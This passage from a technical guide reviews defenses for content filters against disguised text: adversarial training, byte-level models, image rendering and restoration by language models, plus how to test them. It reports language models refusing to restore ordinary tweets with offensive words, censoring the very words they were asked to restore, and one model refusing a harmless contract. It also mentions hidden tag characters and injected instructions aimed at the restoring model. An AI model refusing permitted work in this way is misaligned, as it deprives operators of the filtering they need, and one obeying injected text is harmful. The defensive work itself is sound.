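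In a harder test that also padded comments with harmless words, BERT had a recall of 0.77 on Wikipedia and the denoising model had 0.73. Averaging the two trained models' scores raised recall to 0.80, but this requires running both. Training for the harder test lowered BERT's F1 on plain Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.65.

These figures are probably optimistic for look-alikes because the same program altered the training and test text, using only one look-alike for each letter. Kurita and colleagues point out that this kind of training requires knowing which words senders will disguise. Training the denoising model requires knowing only the kinds of changes they will make.

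### Learning from alterations that people wrote

One remedy is to train filters on disguises from real messages. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, a collection of more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences that people had posted or typed into search engines. Their program groups spellings that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. It also recognizes common visual substitutes, such as 0 for o and @ for a.

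The team then checked how many machine-made alterations of offensive words people use. Only 0.27% of the spellings from a program that swaps in look-alikes appeared in a set of 34 million news comments, compared with 56% of ANTHRO's. A classifier trained on random look-alikes therefore learns mostly from spellings that people rarely use.

To test training as a defense, Le and colleagues trained BERT on a second set of alterations from the news comments, separate from the set used to attack it. A program then tried alterations on each toxic message BERT had caught, until one got through or none were left. Across three datasets, training lowered the program's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. When the program could also generate new misspellings, the rate fell only from 82–97% to 67–72%.

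A classifier that received only a code for the sound of each word did even better against ANTHRO, which succeeded just 2–15% of the time. Invented misspellings succeeded 84–92% of the time, so good results against one kind of disguise may not hold for another.

ANTHRO is weaker evidence about Cyrillic look-alikes, because most of the examples in the paper are misspellings, repeated letters and ordinary symbols. Cleaning the text worked better against look-alikes than training did. The look-alike program succeeded against an untrained BERT 50 to 68% of the time, but 1 to 6% of the time after a standard library converted accents and look-alikes to plain letters. The team withheld the full collection, which covers only English, to prevent misuse and offered access case by case, so most operators will have to build their own.

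### What training costs on ordinary messages

Amazon researchers measured both sides of the trade. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, wrote a program that finds the words a classifier relies on most and replaces them with look-alike spellings, typing errors or synonyms. They then trained a BERT classifier for offensive tweets either on examples from one such program or on examples from five others:

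| Training | Attack success | F1 on plain tweets | Recall on plain tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| one program, also used in the test | 11% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| five other programs | 6% | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The low attack success in the last row is impressive because the classifier had not trained on the program that attacked it. But attack success counts only messages that the classifier catches in plain spelling, and this classifier catches fewer of those than the one in the middle row. If recall on abusive tweets matches the average in the table, the classifier in the middle row still catches about 64% of them after the attack (0.72 × 0.89) and the one in the last row about 60%, so an operator who looked only at attack success would choose the worse filter.

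Look-alikes were one of several changes in that test, so it doesn't show how well training handles them alone. *Baszta*, the Polish safety classifier, was trained on text with look-alikes, but they alone still changed 5.5% of its decisions on 520 prompts. Replacing the look-alikes before classification reduced that to zero. This is close to a best case, since the cleaning step reversed substitutions the developers had made themselves.

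Classifiers trained on disguised text also make errors in other languages. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on altered Korean misclassified 29% of messages with visual changes and 36% of those with added symbols and emoji. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the disguise, because the classifier started from HateBERT, a model built for English.

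### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads single characters or bytes doesn't rely on a vocabulary of words. If a sender replaces one letter of "account" with a look-alike, the model still receives the other six as usual, while a sub-word tokenizer might split the whole word differently. But reading characters or bytes doesn't help the model identify the changed letter, because its bytes don't show which Latin letter it resembles.

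The model has to learn the resemblance from its training text, and to some extent it can. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) trained ByT5, a language model that reads bytes, to predict whether people could read an altered text. It reached an F1 of 0.89 without receiving an image of the text.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the byte model that Google's Perspective adopted in December 2021. At each position, the model scores how useful each block of one to four bytes is, then combines the blocks into an average weighted by those scores. This lets it learn its own units instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary. It then halves the length of the sequence to reduce computation.

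Lees and colleagues tested this model on English comments in which they altered between 0 and 50% of the letters. They mostly replaced letters with digits and symbols, such as 4 for a, and sometimes dropped a vowel. None of the models had been trained on such text. The models did about equally well on unaltered comments. The byte model did better than the others at every level of alteration, although all of them got worse as more letters were altered.

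After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, the byte model returned to its original AUC of 0.86. A sub-word model of similar size reached 0.845, about 2 points below its score on plain text. The difference is real but small, and a good training set may matter more than the choice between bytes and sub-words.

The larger advantage is in handling many languages. On average over 12 languages, the biggest version had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for an earlier multilingual BERT that Google had built for such comments. On messages that mixed languages, the scores were 0.90 and 0.81. Because one model covers all the languages, the service also doesn't have to identify the language first, a step that failed badly on the disguised tweets.

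The usual objection to byte models is that they are slow, because text contains several times as many bytes as sub-words. In a load test, the smaller version took a median of 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests a second on one of Google's older AI chips. The larger version, which went into service, took about 200 milliseconds, partly because it waited to collect enough requests to process as a batch.

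Length limits can be a greater problem. The researchers trained the model on passages of up to 512 bytes, which is about 512 letters of English but only 256 of Russian and 170 Chinese characters. Tag characters take four bytes each, so 128 of them would fill the limit, and deleting invisible characters first is therefore still necessary.

Google first used the byte model for ten newly added languages and kept older models for the existing ones, including English. English-language tests of Perspective from that period therefore did not test the byte model. The service is closing on December 31, so an operator who wants a filter built on a byte model will have to train one or find another provider.

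Models that read individual characters can still be fooled. In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher, Blessing and colleagues tested CANINE, a Google model that reads code points, on question answering. Adding at most five small marks to the text, chosen by a search for the most damaging changes, lowered its F1 score from 0.68 to 0.05. Le and colleagues found that a program that adds accents got past RoBERTa, whose vocabulary is built from bytes, at least 99% of the time, but got past BERT, which removes accents before reading, at most 13% of the time. RoBERTa was almost as safe as BERT when the accents were removed first.

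### Drawing the text and reading it back

Another approach is to draw the message as an image and use character recognition to turn it back into text. A Cyrillic а and a Latin a then look the same, and invisible characters don't appear in the image. The method needs no look-alike table, so it can handle characters that nobody has listed.

Character recognition can also misread ordinary text, which is why it lowered translation quality in "Bad Characters". A service can avoid most of that loss by converting a message to an image only if it contains characters outside ASCII. This works well for English, but it would send every Russian message through character recognition, and a recognizer trained on English might turn the Cyrillic "сор" into the Latin "cop".

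The operator also has to choose a font, text size and image dimensions, and split long messages over several images, because shrinking the text makes it hard to recognize. If a split falls in the middle of a word, the software may misread the word or insert a space.

Some language models accept images directly, which removes the need for separate recognition software. *SinoGlyphBench* compared text and image input for its disguised Chinese messages. This table gives the average percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct:

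| Input | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 84 | 76 |
| Image | 78 | 81 |

Giving models images instead of text helped with look-alikes from other scripts but hurt when the disguise split characters into parts. The comparison is rough because 12 models received text and only 10 could accept images. Still, the gain and the loss were similar in size, so switching entirely to images would reduce one weakness and increase another.

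People can also mislead character recognition. Boucher and colleagues put it in front of IBM's toxicity classifier and searched for small visible marks that would make it misread the text. The classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 32%, while most of the 194 people in a survey read such text without trouble. As with the other worst-case searches, ordinary senders are unlikely to do this much work.

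Drawing the text needs no table, but it works better after some normalization, such as deleting accents where they don't change the meaning.

Rendering a message as an image leaves out text hidden in tag characters, which a language model might still decode from the original. A filter that reads the image therefore suits messages for people better than requests to a chatbot, unless the service deletes the tags from both the copy it filters and the copy it sends to the chatbot.

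### Asking a language model to restore the letters

Unlike a fixed table, a language model can use both the shape of a character and the words around it. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu tested this in a 2025 study of two small 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models a few worked examples and tried two kinds of prompt.

In the direct method, the model must replace the look-alikes in the disguised text with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills in the blanks. For example, "Send me your аccount" becomes "Send me your _ccount". This method doesn't require the model to recognize any particular look-alike, but it discards the character's shape.

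To get test data with known answers, the team took the disguised spellings from 1,000 real tweets and put them into ordinary tweets from a public collection, which gave 29,846 altered tweets. They used 100 of these to write the prompts and 1,000 to choose the best prompts, leaving 28,746 for the test. They also tested the methods on the 700 real disguised tweets that people had restored by hand.

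The next table gives the average similarity to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average number of single-character edits still needed to reach it:

| Method | Similarity, 28,746 altered tweets | Edits needed | Similarity, 700 real tweets | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 7.1 |
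| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 4.3 | 0.57 | 13.0 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 6.6 | 0.53 | 10.8 |
| none | 0.64 | 6.2 | 0.53 | 10.7 |

GPT-4o-mini's direct method was best throughout. The real tweets were harder for every method, probably because many of their writers had disguised the whole message. On these tweets, Llama was worse than Unidecode by both measures, and its indirect method left the text further from the correct version than it was before treatment.

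NFKD didn't help because the disguises were mostly Cyrillic letters, which it leaves unchanged. It scored slightly lower than the untreated text, most likely because it splits accented letters into two characters, the letter and its accent. NFKD would have done much better on tweets written in full-width or mathematical letters.

The comparison also favors the language models, because the team didn't include a look-alike table based on the confusables list. The study shows that a language model beats tools unsuited to the task, but not by how much it would beat such a table.

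### How much detection the restored text recovers

Cooper and colleagues then ran four hate-speech classifiers on the 700 real tweets. These are the F1 scores:

| Classifier | As posted | Llama, direct | GPT-4o-mini, indirect | GPT-4o-mini, direct | Restored by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
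| 4 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

On average, GPT-4o-mini's direct method achieved about 95% of the F1 improvement that human restoration did. Average recall rose from 0.36 to 0.73, compared with 0.74 for human restoration. The text still contained three or four wrong characters per tweet, but evidently few of them were in words that mattered to the classifiers.

Restoring the text and training the classifier work well together. The four classifiers had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.88 when trained and tested on the tweets as posted. With GPT-4o-mini's direct restorations, the scores were 0.92 or 0.93, almost the same as with human restorations. An operator who retrains a classifier should therefore still restore the text first.

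### How restoration by a language model fails

Both models sometimes censored the words they were supposed to restore. In one tweet, a swear word had just one look-alike character, in place of the letter c, and Llama replaced most of the word with asterisks. This is worse than an ordinary error, because the censored word is often the one the filter needs to detect. A prompt that tells the model to keep offensive words might help, and the operator can search the output for asterisks that were not in the original.

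The indirect method left underscores in 15 of 200 tweets with GPT-4o-mini and in 20 with Llama, mostly in hashtags. It can also do little to recover a word made up entirely of look-alikes, because the word turns into a row of blanks. A message in Russian would become only blanks, so the method is unsuitable for a multilingual service.

Llama also refused to process some tweets. Of 40 sets of prompt examples, 8 led it to refuse more than a tenth of the tweets with the direct method, and 12 did so with the indirect method. With the worst set, it refused 95% of tweets. The sets with high refusal rates usually contained offensive language. GPT-4o-mini never refused in these tests. A service needs a rule for handling refusals, because treating them as "nothing found" would let the most offensive messages through.

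The model may also guess wrong and produce fluent text that the sender didn't write, as happened with the altered exam problems. A wrong guess could turn an innocent name into an insult, so the restored text should go only to the filter. The message may also contain instructions for the restoring model, so a reply that is much longer or shorter than the original is worth checking.

The 2025 scores are now best treated as a lower bound on how well language models can restore this kind of text. Both models were small even in 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, including the two that read the disguised contracts correctly. But a stronger model may still refuse harmless text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with one of those contracts.

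Newer tests also show that asking a model to restore disguised text is different from warning it about the disguise. In *SinoGlyphBench*, a warning that the text might contain disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions that survived the disguise by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. *RiskChainBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests whether models can restore disguised messages and investigate the web pages behind them, which is closer to what a fraud team does.

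### Choosing a defense

| Method | Added delay | Languages | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on disguised text | none | those in the training data | new disguises, more false alarms |
| Byte model | small | many with one model | resemblances it hasn't learned |
| Image reading | drawing and recognition | those the font and reader support | misread letters, small added marks |
| Restoration by a language model | usually the longest | many, with a suitable prompt | refusals, censored words, wrong guesses |

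For most services, the best starting point is the normalization procedure followed by a classifier trained on disguised messages from their own traffic. Both are fast enough to run on every message. The slower methods are most useful for the few messages that still contain suspicious characters after normalization.

Message volume limits how widely a service can use a language model. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 messages, the less precise rule flagged 24,650. If restoring a message takes one second, restoring all of them would take 278 hours of model time, while restoring only the flagged ones would take about 7. Most of those flags are wrong, but a false alarm here adds only a second of processing.

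If live chat can't allow even that one-second delay, the service can deliver the message, restore its text afterwards and remove the message if necessary. It can also use the language model offline. Once a day, the model restores a sample of flagged messages, a person checks the new look-alikes it found, and the operator adds them to the table. This takes few resources and improves the fast filter.

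A service that handles only one language can use simple rules that would corrupt text in others. A byte model is attractive for a multilingual service because it doesn't depend on a language label. If the service uses a language model instead, the operator has to prompt it for each word's normal spelling in its own language, not for Latin letters. The operator should test this on ordinary Russian and Greek before using it on disguised English.

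The more harm a missed message could do, the more methods are worth combining. Readers will often report an insult that the filter misses, so cleaning and a trained classifier may be enough. For threats, fraud or dangerous requests to a chatbot, the service can hold the message until it has scored the original, the cleaned copy and the restored copy, then act on the highest score, though this causes more false alarms.

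### Repeating the paired test

The operator should repeat the paired test before relying on any of these defenses, with one addition. Cleaning leaves the classifier unchanged, but retraining or replacing it can also change the results on plain text. Both the old and the new filter therefore have to process the plain and disguised versions. These recall figures are invented:

| Filter | Plain | Disguised | Overall, if 10% of harmful messages are disguised |
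|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.765 |
| New, version A | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.785 |
| New, version B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Version B makes the service worse, but it would get a perfect score on a test that compared only its own plain and disguised results, because those results are the same. The threshold can also distort the comparison, because a retrained classifier may give higher scores to everything. Testers can avoid this by setting each version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on plain harmless messages. The test also needs disguised harmless messages and ordinary ones in every major language.

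The disguises in the test must be absent from the look-alike table, the training set and the prompt examples. The test should also include a script left out of the training data, such as Armenian. If recall is good for Cyrillic but poor for Armenian, the classifier has memorized particular characters and will probably fail on new ones.

The operator should decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable and test enough messages to tell whether the filter stays within that limit. For example, the limit might be 5 percentage points. In a test with 200 harmful messages, the new filter misses 10 disguised messages that it caught in plain spelling and catches 4 that it missed in plain spelling. The net loss is 3 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6, so the true loss could be over the limit. With 800 messages and the same proportions, the interval is about 1.2 to 4.8, so the filter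 passes.

The filter has to pass on each type of disguise separately. If a language model restores the text, someone should also read a sample of its output, since censoring an insult and guessing wrong need different fixes. Refusals and timeouts count as misses unless the service actually holds those messages.

A pass applies only to the versions tested. Providers can change a hosted model without giving it a new version number, as Google did with Perspective. Running a small fixed set of messages through the filter every day will reveal such a change, and a full test with recent disguises every few months will show whether senders have switched to new ones that the filter misses. If the filter fails on only a few characters, adding them to the look-alike table is usually quicker and safer than retraining the filter.
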